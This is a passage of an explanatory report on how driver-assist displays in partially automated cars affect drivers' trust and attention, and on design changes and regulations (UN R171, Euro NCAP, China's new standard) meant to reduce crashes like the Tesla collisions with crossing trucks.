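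At Williston, the driver had more time and didn't need to stop. If that truck was about as long as the one at Delray Beach (68 feet), it needed only about 1.1 more seconds to clear the Tesla's path. A driver who reacted when the truck started to move could have arrived 1.2 seconds later by slowing to 44 mph at about 0.22 g. That is gentler than an emergency stop, but it would leave almost no gap behind the trailer, so most drivers would brake harder. The truck was visible for about 10 seconds, so he could also have started slowing before it moved.

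Slowing down would have helped much less at Delray Beach. The truck was moving at only 11 mph and needed about 1.8 seconds more to clear the car's path. If the driver had started braking 1.5 seconds after the truck moved, he would have had to slow almost to a stop to arrive that much later. To steer around the back of the trailer, he would have had to move about 29 feet to the right. He had only about 23 feet, counting the turn lane, the bicycle lane and his half of the travel lane, so he would have had to brake as well or leave the road. Partial braking would still have made the crash less violent. A car has about a fifth as much energy at 32 mph as at 69 mph, although at 32 mph it could still go under the trailer.

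## What a detailed picture does to trust and attention

Drivers who expect the car to brake will probably wait a moment before braking themselves, and at Delray Beach even a short wait would have been too long. A display can change what drivers expect, and several research groups have varied a car's display to see how people respond.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues showed some drivers seven bars in the instrument cluster that indicated how well the automation could cope. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports that drivers who saw the bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. Also in 2013, Beller and colleagues tested a simple human-like symbol that appeared when the automation reached its limits. Their drivers also did better, taking over with more time left before a collision,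 but unlike Helldin's drivers, they trusted the automation more.

Neither Helldin's bars nor Beller's symbol showed what was causing the uncertainty. That omission has been suggested as a reason for the lower trust in Helldin's experiment, but it doesn't explain why trust fell there and rose in Beller's. Drivers responded better in both experiments, so a trust rating alone is a poor guide to what a driver will do when the automation fails.

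### Trust, awareness and correct trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the car, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the ride. They call trust calibrated if it is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. Awareness means perceiving what is on the road, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

Average trust reveals very little about correct trust. Suppose a car misses 1 vehicle in 50, and drivers rate their trust from 1 to 5 at each vehicle they meet. With display A, they always give a 4. With display B, they give a 4 when the car has detected the vehicle and a 2 when it hasn't. The average for display A is 4.00, and for display B it is

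0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 2 = 3.96.

Only the drivers with display B know when they need to brake, but the two groups would give nearly the same answers on a questionnaire at the end of the trip.

Drivers' trust can also rise without a matching rise in awareness. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, put 30 drivers in a simulator on a 70 mph highway. The car steered and held its speed but could not go around a stopped vehicle. While it drove, the drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. On one drive the car gave no messages, on another it announced obstacles, and on a third it also suggested what to do. Both kinds of message raised trust. The fuller one also raised the drivers' self-reported awareness, but with the shorter one, drivers relied on the car more without reporting significantly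 better awareness.

In an experiment by Koo and colleagues that Colley and colleagues describe, drivers trusted the car most when it explained only why it was acting. But they drove most safely when it also explained how it was acting, even though this extra information could overload them.

### Coloring in what the car detects

In 2017, Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues set out to show in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* that a car could gain people's trust by displaying its interpretation of the scene. They compared a miniature world, much like the drawing in a Tesla, with a simulated chauffeur. The miniature world raised trust most, although participants disagreed about whether such a display was necessary. Because the study aimed to increase trust, its result doesn't show whether people trusted the car at the right moments.

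Colley and colleagues tested whether the position of the picture matters. In their first experiment, 32 people watched five 50-second videos of a simulated city ride. In four of the videos, the car colored in the objects it had detected, either on a tablet in the center of the dashboard or on the windshield, directly over the real objects. Each type of display had one version that colored in only road users and another that also colored in signposts. The remaining video showed no detections.

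| Display | Trust | Self-rated awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No detections shown | 4.29 | 16.25 |
| Tablet, with signposts | 4.65 | 16.94 |
| Windshield, with signposts | 5.17 | 19.56 |

The windshield version did significantly better than the tablet on both measures. The tablet version, inspired by current Tesla and Mercedes cars, did little better than no display. Adding signposts made the windshield display easier to use but the tablet harder, probably because viewers had to match each extra object on the tablet with one on the street. Drivers face the same difficulty when they compare a dashboard drawing with the road.

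The awareness scores come from a questionnaire that asks people how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they supplied. The usual formula is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Averaged over both versions of each display, this gives 14.41 − (12.64 − 17.27) = 19.04 for the windshield and 12.56 − (13.69 − 18.28) = 17.15 for the tablet. Viewers of the windshield display felt they understood more but reported giving slightly less attention (17.27 against 18.28). The questionnaire also can't show whether someone missed a hazard, since a person who has overlooked a truck may sincerely report understanding the scene. Freezing the simulation and asking viewers what is on the road is a more direct method.

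In the first experiment, the car colored every object perfectly. In the second, Colley and colleagues used video of a real drive through the German city of Ulm and had a neural network color the objects. The network made mistakes, and the colors flickered. The 41 viewers rated their awareness higher with the overlay (21.02) than without it (16.61), but their trust hardly differed (3.32 with it and 3.31 without).

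One viewer wrote that the overlay had revealed how poor the recognition was, and that they had trusted the car too much without it. The researchers hoped for this reaction, but it is a single comment. On average, viewers rated the car's ability to recognize things significantly higher with the flawed overlay than with none. They may have taken the colors as evidence of competence and given less weight to the flickering. The trust scores were equal, but some viewers may have become more trusting and others less.

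### Predictions, plans and too much information

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) assigned each of 216 online viewers to one of eight versions of a real drive, with about 27 people per version. The versions covered every combination of three overlays: detected objects, predictions of what other road users would do, and the car's own planned path.

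Viewers liked the predictions least. When they disliked the graphics, they also thought less of the car's abilities, although every version showed the same drive. The researchers also found signs that people generally trusted automated vehicles too much. According to a later summary by some of the same researchers, showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort.

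The researchers had drawn both kinds of path by hand in video-editing software, so no planning system produced the line that raised trust. A driver who sees a smooth path on the screen can reasonably treat it as a sign of where the car is about to go, but its appearance is not evidence that the software has accounted for every vehicle.

More information doesn't always increase trust. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compares explanations designed to support three levels of awareness: perceiving the situation, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Trust was highest at the middle level. The researchers think the lowest level gave people too little information and the highest gave them more than they needed. But the middle level also took more mental effort than having no explanation, especially when the explanation was only visual.

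### When people learn about the mistakes

Most displays that show what a car detects also show some of its errors. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested how passengers react to these errors. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. The car explained its actions aloud, saying, for example, that it was stopping because a cyclist was crossing its lane.

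On one ride, the explanations used "vehicle" for every car, bicycle and motorbike, which was vague enough to hide any error. On another, they were specific and 1 of the 22 was wrong. On the third, 12 of the 24 were wrong. The car might call a pedestrian a cyclist, but it always drove correctly. Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

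| Average for each ride | Vague explanations | Specific, about 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when they heard many mistakes. Their wish to take over also rose between the two rides with specific explanations, but not significantly. The safety scores of 4.89 and 4.93 are practically the same, so they don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. Vague explanations, which hid the errors, kept passengers about as calm as specific explanations that were nearly always right.

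The eye-tracking results may matter more for a driver. Omeiza and colleagues measured how far each passenger's gaze was from that of a researcher who kept watching the lane and the road users the car mentioned. The average distance was 7.66 when the explanations were nearly always right and 3.20 when half were wrong. One passenger said they had wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to keep checking the car's decisions. Passengers may therefore have watched the road less when the explanations were accurate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared everyone's gaze with one person's and used a different route for each ride.

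The errors were wrong labels, which passengers could check against the road. When a display omits a hazard, there is no label to check, so passengers may not feel the same healthy anxiety.

*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Woide and colleagues on a bird's-eye display of detected vehicles. The display built trust only when people could check it against the road, and it undermined trust when it showed vehicles that did not exist.

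Visible errors don't necessarily keep trust low over time. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch real driving videos twice a day for three days. The overlays came from working recognition software, so they sometimes confused a cyclist with a pedestrian or predicted a crossing that didn't happen. Viewers had mixed feelings about these inconsistencies, yet their trust and sense of safety rose. Six uneventful sessions might have had the same effect with any display. Still, the result gives owners reason to doubt that occasional errors on the screen will keep them cautious for months.

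### A display tuned to raise trust

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that adjusts the picture to suit each viewer. Over three days, 74 people recruited online watched simulated rides. The software could change 16 settings, such as how strongly to color detected objects and whether to draw the planned path. After each rating, it estimated which settings the viewer would prefer and tried those next. The researchers designed it to increase trust and the sense of safety and to reduce mental effort, among other goals.

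After the first day, the researchers randomly split the people who had a display into two groups. The software kept adjusting the design once a day for one group, while the other group kept the design from the first day. Among viewers whose display kept changing, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, and mental effort fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale. The other group rated its displays lower overall and found them less useful and attractive as the days passed.

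None of the 16 settings affected the car's driving ability, so the software had learned to increase trust without making the car any better at driving. Its goals included no penalty for a design that made people trust the car at the wrong moments. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures were subjective and that they did not test actual safety, awareness or takeovers. They add that the changes could affect how people monitor the car. Some of the improvement probably came from novelty and practice, since mental effort and perceived safety changed mostly between the first and second days.

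A carmaker that tested screen designs by asking owners how confident they felt would have the same problem, because a display that left out uncertain objects and never flickered might score well.

### Which experiments tested correct trust

To test whether people trust the car correctly, researchers have to compare how much people rely on it when it is working and when it is failing. Beller and colleagues came fairly close by varying both the automation's reliability and whether drivers saw the symbol. Drivers who saw it had more time to avoid a collision when the automation failed, and they understood better that it could fail.

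*Automation Transparency*, a simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, addresses correct trust most directly. The display showed several levels of uncertainty, and drivers adjusted their behavior to the level, including how they watched the road. Their takeovers were also safer. But the visual display increased their workload and interfered with other tasks. In later work, the same group added a light strip and a vibrating seat, which let people give more attention to the road.

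| Experiment | Role of participants | Trust | Awareness or behavior | Test of correct trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helldin, 2013 | Drivers who could take over | Lower with uncertainty bars | Took control sooner | Indirect, through takeovers |
| Beller, 2013 | Drivers who could take over | Higher with the symbol | More time before a collision | Partial, with reliable and unreliable automation |
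| *Automation Transparency* | Simulator drivers | Better matched to uncertainty | Gaze followed uncertainty | Yes |
| Petersen and colleagues | Simulator drivers with another task | Higher with either message | Higher awareness with the fuller message | No |
| Colley and colleagues, real video | Viewers imagining a ride | Unchanged | Higher self-rated awareness | No |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Passengers in virtual reality | Felt less safe with more errors | Gaze varied between rides | Partial, between whole rides |
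| Colley and colleagues, 2026 | Viewers imagining a ride | Rose while tuning continued | Not measured | No |

Even the uncertainty experiments don't show what would happen when a truck is missing from the display. If the software doesn't detect the truck and its confidence is otherwise high, the uncertainty bars may stay as reassuring as the drawing.

None of these experiments deliberately removed a real vehicle from the display to test whether people still trusted the car and when they braked. The Mercedes-Benz videos included a vehicle that the car had not detected, but viewers had no chance to brake. There is reasonably good evidence that a detailed picture can raise trust, but the claim that it makes drivers slower to respond to a vehicle it omits remains untested.

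### Marked and unmarked hazards

A picture can also affect what people notice, whether or not it changes their trust. Yeh and Wickens (2001) studied this in a military search task where symbols, which psychologists call cues, marked the location of some targets. The cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This makes sense, because attention given to a marked place is not available for the rest of the scene.

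Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver meets 100 hazards and would miss 10% of them if none were marked. With a driver-assist display that marks 95 of them, the driver misses only 2% of the marked hazards but 40% of the 5 unmarked ones.

| | Missed without marks | Missed with marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 hazards the car detects | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 hazards the car does not detect | 0.5 | 2.0 |
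| Total | 10.0 | 3.9 |

An experiment that reported only the total would clearly favor the display, even though it makes drivers worse at catching the hazards that only they can respond to. Drivers now miss four times as many of the 5 hazards the car doesn't detect. They do better on the hazards it does detect, but the car may brake by itself for many of those, so that improvement matters less than it seems.

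The result applies most directly to windshield displays, which place marks on the road scene itself. If a display outlines six pedestrians in red, a driver might overlook a seventh without an outline. Colley and colleagues instead assume that people will think the car hasn't detected an unmarked object. Their viewers could see marked and unmarked objects side by side, without looking down at a screen. The ratings can't show which assumption is right, because the researchers did not ask whether viewers had spotted particular people the software missed.

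A dashboard drawing doesn't highlight any part of the real road, so it can't pull the driver's eyes from one side of the street to the other the way a cue can. But it can pull them down to the screen, which makes every hazard on the road harder to see, whether or not the screen shows it. A crossing truck is also much larger than the hidden targets in a search task. The military results are a good reason to test drivers for missed hazards, but they don't provide a miss rate that applies to a Tesla's touchscreen.

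### Passengers, simulator drivers and owners

Many of these experiments concern people with no duty to drive. Colley and colleagues hoped that greater awareness would make users less inclined to take over, so that the automation could work uninterrupted. This goal is sensible for a passenger in a car that can drive itself, but reluctance to take over is dangerous in the driver of a Level 2 car.

Simulator drivers resemble owners more closely, but their incentives can be quite different. Petersen and colleagues gave drivers a point for each completed search and took away 15 points if they came within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes. At 70 mph, a car covers that distance in about 2.4 seconds. The researchers counted it as a sign of trust when drivers looked at the road less or waited longer to take over. By that measure, the Williston driver's behavior would have indicated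 a lot of trust.

Those drivers were also about 26 years old on average, and 80% had never used adaptive cruise control. An owner has months of experience, mostly with a system that works, and risks a real collision rather than a lost bonus. Researchers asked the viewers of the videos to follow the ride closely, but no one asks an owner to study the screen. An owner may therefore learn less from a detailed picture than the viewers did, but may also find it less distracting.

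Some evidence suggests that pictures and driver assistance can help. In an experiment by Lindemann and colleagues, a windshield display that highlighted threats improved awareness in both good and poor visibility, compared with a display of only speed and navigation. Colley and colleagues also cite two studies in real vehicles that support showing detected objects and the planned path to keep trust at an appropriate level. These studies weaken the argument that a display necessarily misleads people, although they concern highly automated driving.

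The IIHS experiment with the pink teddy bear is better evidence about Level 2 drivers. Drivers familiar with partial automation were more aware of their surroundings with it switched on, perhaps because steering took less of their attention and they could look around more. However, the researchers compared driving with and without assistance, not one display with another, so the picture on the screen may not have affected the drivers' awareness.

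Drivers can also notice an object without responding to it. In test-track experiments, a notable number of drivers hit an object in their path after a period of highly reliable assisted driving. An owner who sees a truck might likewise wait for the car to brake, and a display that draws every ordinary car correctly could strengthen that habit.

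## Design changes and rules meant to reduce the risk

Drivers who are used to waiting for the car to brake need a reason to brake before it does, and the carmaker could show that reason on the display. The carmaker could also rely less on the driver's judgement by limiting the roads where the system works, monitoring where the driver is looking, or making the car brake automatically.

Any of these changes would have had little time to help in the Delray Beach crash, because the truck started across the road only about 4 seconds before the impact. The estimates below again assume a 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 0.7 g.

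### Changes to the picture

Tesla's generic shape for unidentified objects helps when the software detects something but can't classify it. At Delray Beach, the camera system did not consistently detect the truck, so the lack of a label was at most part of the problem. If the display had shown a plain block for every brief camera detection, one might have appeared while the truck was still beside the road. But the display would probably also have shown blocks for shadows and signposts, and the driver had only seconds to tell them apart.

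A display could also mark the area the car's sensors cover, for example by shading the road beyond their range or behind the crest of a hill. Drivers could then tell whether a lane appears empty because the sensors detected nothing there or because they do not cover it. This might have helped the people who watched the Mercedes-Benz videos, where the car had not detected another vehicle because it was out of range.

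Marking the sensors' range on the display could have done harm in the Delray Beach crash. The sensors on the Model S in the Williston crash reached about 671 feet. If those on the newer Model 3 at Delray Beach reached about as far, the truck was well inside the marked area when it started to cross 400 feet away, and the display would have shown that part of the road as within sensor range and empty.

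Detection range also depends on the object. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of approval rules for Level 2 systems from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines detection range as the distance at which a system "can reliably recognise an object". It requires makers of systems that change lanes to declare a separate range for motorcycles. An accurate map would therefore need one boundary for the backs of cars and another for motorcycles. In 2019, such a map might have had no area to mark for the sides of trailers.

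Fading or blurring uncertain objects would keep a barely detected truck from looking as solid as any other. This change has the best experimental support, because drivers in experiments on uncertainty displays took over sooner or more safely. In the Delray Beach crash, the display could have shown a faint truck if the software gave it a middling score in some frames, but the driver would have had to be looking at the touchscreen to see it.

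Drawing uncertain detections faintly could clutter the display. In an invented example, a display omits 10 real vehicles an hour, and faint drawings would reveal 5 of them but add 100 objects that aren't there. The driver would see a faint object about every 34 seconds. Only 1 in 21 would be real, so most people would soon stop checking.

### A confident miss leaves nothing to show

Generic shapes and faded drawings can show an object only if the software has some sign of it. In the earlier table of invented scores, the street sweeper had 0.45 and the half-hidden motorcycle 0.30. A display that faintly drew everything between 0.2 and 0.6 would show both, along with the shadow under the bridge. But if the software has learned that a long pale rectangle is background, it might give the side of a trailer a score of 0.02, the same as a patch of sky, and any cutoff low enough to draw the trailer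 would also draw the sky.

When the software reaches a wrong answer with high confidence, the display has no uncertainty to show. Uncertainty bars like Helldin's could therefore still look reassuring when a trailer is across an otherwise clear road.

A live camera view would show the trailer even if the software missed or misidentified it, but the driver would have to look away from the road to see the display, and the image would be smaller than the view through the windshield.

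### Warning about a type of hazard

Engineers can know that a system is bad at detecting crossing trucks even when the software fails to detect a particular one. A maker could display a warning such as "This system may not brake for crossing traffic", so that drivers would know an empty lane on the screen does not mean that no truck is crossing. Of the display changes considered here, only this one helps when the software misses a hazard and registers no uncertainty.

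In the AAA Foundation's simulator study, drivers who understood the limits of cruise control responded earlier when it missed an object. This indirectly supports showing those limits on a screen, but the drivers in the study had learned them beforehand rather than reading them while driving.

Warnings about junctions are hard to time. In the five miles around the Delray Beach crash, 34 roads and driveways joined the highway, an average of one every 780 feet. At 69 mph, a car passes one about every 7.7 seconds. A message at each junction would hardly ever leave the screen, and the driver would learn to ignore it.

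A single message when the driver switches on Autosteer would be less annoying. At Delray Beach, it would have appeared 9.9 seconds before impact, giving the driver almost 6 seconds to look up before the truck moved, which might have been enough. But he drove the road every day, and by March he could have dismissed the same message dozens of times.

### Limiting the system to suitable roads

If a warning about cross traffic would have to stay on the screen for miles, the system arguably shouldn't be available on that road. A car can use GPS and a map to identify the type of road and keep the system off where other roads cross it, without having to detect a crossing truck. The NTSB asked for this safeguard in H-17-41.

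Without Autosteer on US 441, the driver would have had more reason to look ahead, although cruise control alone could still have kept the car at 69 mph. Of the changes that needed no new detection technology in 2019, disabling Autosteer on that road probably had the best chance of preventing the crash.

When the NTSB asked NHTSA to check that makers build in limits on where driver-assist systems can be used, NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" and would act if it identified a defect trend or a system that did not perform as designed. The NTSB classed that response as unacceptable. NHTSA's approach has a gap. Autopilot performed as designed when it switched on at Delray Beach, because Tesla had designed it to work wherever the lane markings were good enough.

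UNECE requires makers to declare the conditions in which each feature works. The system must try to detect when it has left those conditions. When it detects this, it must stop assisting and notify the driver at once. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. If a maker declared that same limit, the system would have to stop assisting on a road like US 441 once it recognized the road type. But a maker may instead declare that a feature works on ordinary roads. If the system can't detect one of its declared limits, the maker has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't affect safe operation.

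The regulation also defines highways loosely. It requires a physical barrier or space between opposing traffic and a ban on pedestrians and cyclists. US 441 does not qualify because it has bicycle lanes, but a divided road with farm driveways would qualify if it banned pedestrians and cyclists.

A May 2026 proposal would add a stricter road category, the "highway-like road", which would have no road intersections, according to *UN R171* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The purpose is partly to allow more automation. An April version, also listed there, would let cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on such roads withhold reminders to hold the wheel.

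Tesla objected to road limits, arguing that a Level 2 driver decides where the system is suitable. The UN rules also leave full responsibility with the driver, but they still require makers to guard against "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A driver who is legally responsible for watching the road can still be likely to stop watching it, and after the Williston crash a maker had good reason to expect that.

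### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera aimed at the driver can estimate where the driver is looking and trigger a warning if they look away from the road for too long. Such a warning would have been stricter than the 25-second steering-wheel reminder in the car that crashed at Delray Beach.

Under Regulation 171, a car traveling faster than 10 km/h must warn the driver to look back at the road within 5 seconds of the driver looking away. It must intensify the warning within another 3 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within 10 seconds of the stronger warning, or at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away. UNECE doesn't count looking at the dashboard or instrument panel as watching the road, so a driver who stares at the driver-assist display should also get a warning.

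Euro NCAP rates assisted driving separately from its crash-safety stars. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives the example of a car that, in manual driving, warns the driver after they have looked away for 3 seconds. When assistance is on, the manufacturer may extend this time to 4.5 seconds in easy conditions, but not in all conditions.

Nobody knows whether the Delray Beach driver looked away for the whole 7.7 seconds in which the car detected no force on the wheel. The table shows what each limit would have meant if he did, assuming he would have looked up at the warning and reacted to the truck as soon as he could see it moving.

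| Longest look allowed | Warning comes | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds (Regulation 171) | 2.7 s before impact | Hits the trailer at about 47 mph |
| 4.5 seconds (Euro NCAP example, relaxed) | 3.2 s before impact | Hits the trailer at about 34 mph |
| 3 seconds (Euro NCAP example, manual) | 4.7 s before impact | Stops about 26 feet short |

A limit two seconds shorter would have prevented the driver's 47 mph crash. If he had instead looked away as soon as Autosteer came on, even the 5-second limit would have made him look up before the truck moved.

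Camera systems also need a threshold for when a driver has looked back at the road. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds could reset the timer in the San Antonio driver's Ford, and Regulation 171 sets the same minimum. The regulation also requires the glance to be long enough for the situation, and requires manufacturers to have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away. Euro NCAP awards separate points for detecting repeated short glances and phone use.

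No camera can fully solve the problem seen in Philadelphia, where the driver's eyes were directed toward the road but probably focused on a phone. UNECE acknowledges that current systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver looks at the road while thinking about something else.

Some systems also lock out drivers who keep ignoring warnings. Tesla added a lockout after the Williston crash, and Euro NCAP gives bonus points to systems that stay off for the rest of the journey after about three distractions in 30 minutes. A lockout suits a trip like the one at Williston, where the driver got seven reminders, but it could do little at Delray Beach, where Autosteer had been on for less than 10 seconds.

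### Braking for crossing vehicles

Automatic braking for crossing vehicles removes the driver's reaction time, which matters a great deal when only 4 seconds are available. The truck's front bumper reached the Tesla's path about 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 263 feet away. Braking from 69 mph takes 227 feet, so if the car had braked at that moment, it would have stopped about 36 feet short. If the software had taken half a second to confirm the truck, the car would have hit the trailer at about 18 mph, but it would have stopped in time if it had braked at 0.9 g on a dry road.

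Brakes were good enough in 2019, but detection was still inadequate. Speed was also an obstacle. The NTSB noted that NHTSA tested forward collision warning at no more than 45 mph. Stopping from 69 mph takes about 2.4 times the distance needed at 45 mph.

Manufacturers' main objection is still false alarms, because a car that brakes this early would also brake hard for hatchbacks that are about to move out of its path.

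Current rules don't clearly require a solution. Regulation 171 requires makers to declare the top speed at which their system can avoid various hazards without the driver's help. The list for ordinary driving includes stopped cars, cars that cut in, and pedestrians and bicycles crossing the road, but not crossing cars or trucks. Crossing vehicles appear in a separate list for maneuvers such as turns and intersections, where a maker may answer "Not Applicable". Makers can also add their own scenarios.

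### Radio between vehicles

With vehicle-to-vehicle radio, each vehicle regularly broadcasts its position, speed and direction. A car that receives the message can work out whether the two vehicles' paths will cross, even if the other vehicle is behind a hill or in the dark. It doesn't need to recognize the side of a trailer or measure sideways movement by radar, and its display could draw a truck from the message alone.

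The NTSB's report on the Williston crash listed vehicle-to-vehicle communication as one of five safety issues. It repeated two 2013 recommendations that NHTSA set performance standards for the technology and require its installation. NHTSA proposed such a requirement in 2017 and withdrew the proposal in 2023.

The largest drawback is that both vehicles need a radio. If a share *s* of vehicles have one and vehicles meet at random, the chance that both vehicles in an encounter are equipped is *s*². With 30% of vehicles equipped, that is 9%, and with 90% it is still only 81%. Early buyers would get little for their money, which is a good argument for making the radios compulsory but also a reason the policy is expensive.

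At Delray Beach, a radio warning could have given the car about 4 seconds' notice, enough for automatic braking and just enough for an alert driver. The warning could hardly have come much earlier, because trucks slowing for a stop sign normally stop, so warning about each one would usually be a false alarm.

The truck's radio message would also have needed to give the correct combined length of the tractor and trailer. The Tesla hit the trailer about 42 feet behind the truck's front bumper, so software that had only the tractor's length might have calculated that the road would be clear. According to the NTSB, the truck driver had dropped off one trailer at the farm that morning and connected another. Trucks change trailers often, and the length in the message would have to be updated each time.

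### Training that drivers will use

Training drivers on a system's limits can improve their responses, as the simulator study found, but only if owners take the training. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026), a pilot study that Virginia Tech released in March, proposes offering training inside the car when a driver wants to know how something works. Its abstract reports that formal instruction produces better understanding than trial and error alone, but that drivers clearly prefer trial and error. According to the abstract, it is still unknown whether drivers would use in-car training, even if it were readily available. The abstract gives no figures for use of the training or for responses to hazards, so the pilot is not yet evidence that in-car training prevents crashes.

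Makers seeking UN approval for a driver-assist system must have a strategy for getting drivers to review information about it, such as a notice at the start of a drive. UNECE concedes that it cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, gives 3 points for a quick-start guide that covers the system's limits and 2 more if the car can play the guide on its own screen.

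The Delray Beach driver's wife told the NTSB that he had researched Teslas for several years before buying one. Training might have helped him if it had included a plain warning that the car could miss a truck crossing in front of it. A general reminder to stay attentive would have repeated what was already in the manual.

### What the rules require

Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars in December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation found that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. The update still let drivers use Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, and it did not require the display to show any information about undetected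 objects. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

Regulation 171 came into force on September 22, 2024, in the countries that apply it. The United States is not one of them. In June 2026 a UN committee adopted a further set of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway had welcomed the amendments' changes to driver monitoring but worried that more hands-off driving and more maneuvers started by the car would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated ones.

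Euro NCAP's scheme is voluntary, and its current version dates from July 2026. It gives up to 100 points each for how well the car assists (*A*), how well it keeps the driver engaged (*E*) and how well it handles emergencies (*B*). The total is

min(*A*, *E*) + *B*.

Euro NCAP adds a car's score for emergencies to the lower of its scores for assistance and engagement, so a maker can't make up for poor driver monitoring with better steering. A car with 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for emergencies scores 140, which earns a grade of "Good". If the assistance score counted instead, the car would score 170 and be graded "Very good". Euro NCAP also awards 10 points for a name that includes a word like "assist", and none for one that includes "auto" or "pilot", such as "Autopilot".

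The next table compares what the two sets of rules ask a car to tell its driver.

| Situation | UN Regulation 171 | Euro NCAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistance is on, off or changing | Car must inform the driver | Up to 21.25 points |
| The car has detected a vehicle ahead | Not on the list of required information | Up to 3.75 points |
| A sensor is blocked | Car must inform the driver once it detects the fault | Up to 25 points, mostly for refusing to assist |
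| The system has detected that it is reaching a design limit | Car must inform the driver | Points if the handbook states the limits |
| The car has not detected a vehicle ahead that is really there | No requirement | No points |

Both cover the system's status but not the objects it fails to detect. A simple car icon like the one in the Mercedes-Benz could earn all 3.75 points for a vehicle ahead if it is always on and in the driver's line of sight, but it would still be gray both when the lane is empty and when the system has missed a truck.

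UNECE rules address missed objects before a car goes on sale. The maker must analyze dangers that arise when a system has no fault but interprets its surroundings incorrectly, and the approval authority must check whether a driver could cope with situations such as an "object difficult to detect". This may make cars safer, but the owner sees none of it on the screen, and the written information that makers must provide about the system's limits can be as general as Tesla's "may not detect all objects".

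On July 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a compulsory standard for combined driver assistance systems, GB 47955—2026 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have these systems.

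China's safety standard for assisted driving covers systems that stay in one lane, systems that change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists human-machine interaction, data recording, user instructions and user training among the standard's subjects. A rule requiring a display to tell drivers what it can miss could fall under these subjects, but the list doesn't establish that the standard contains one.
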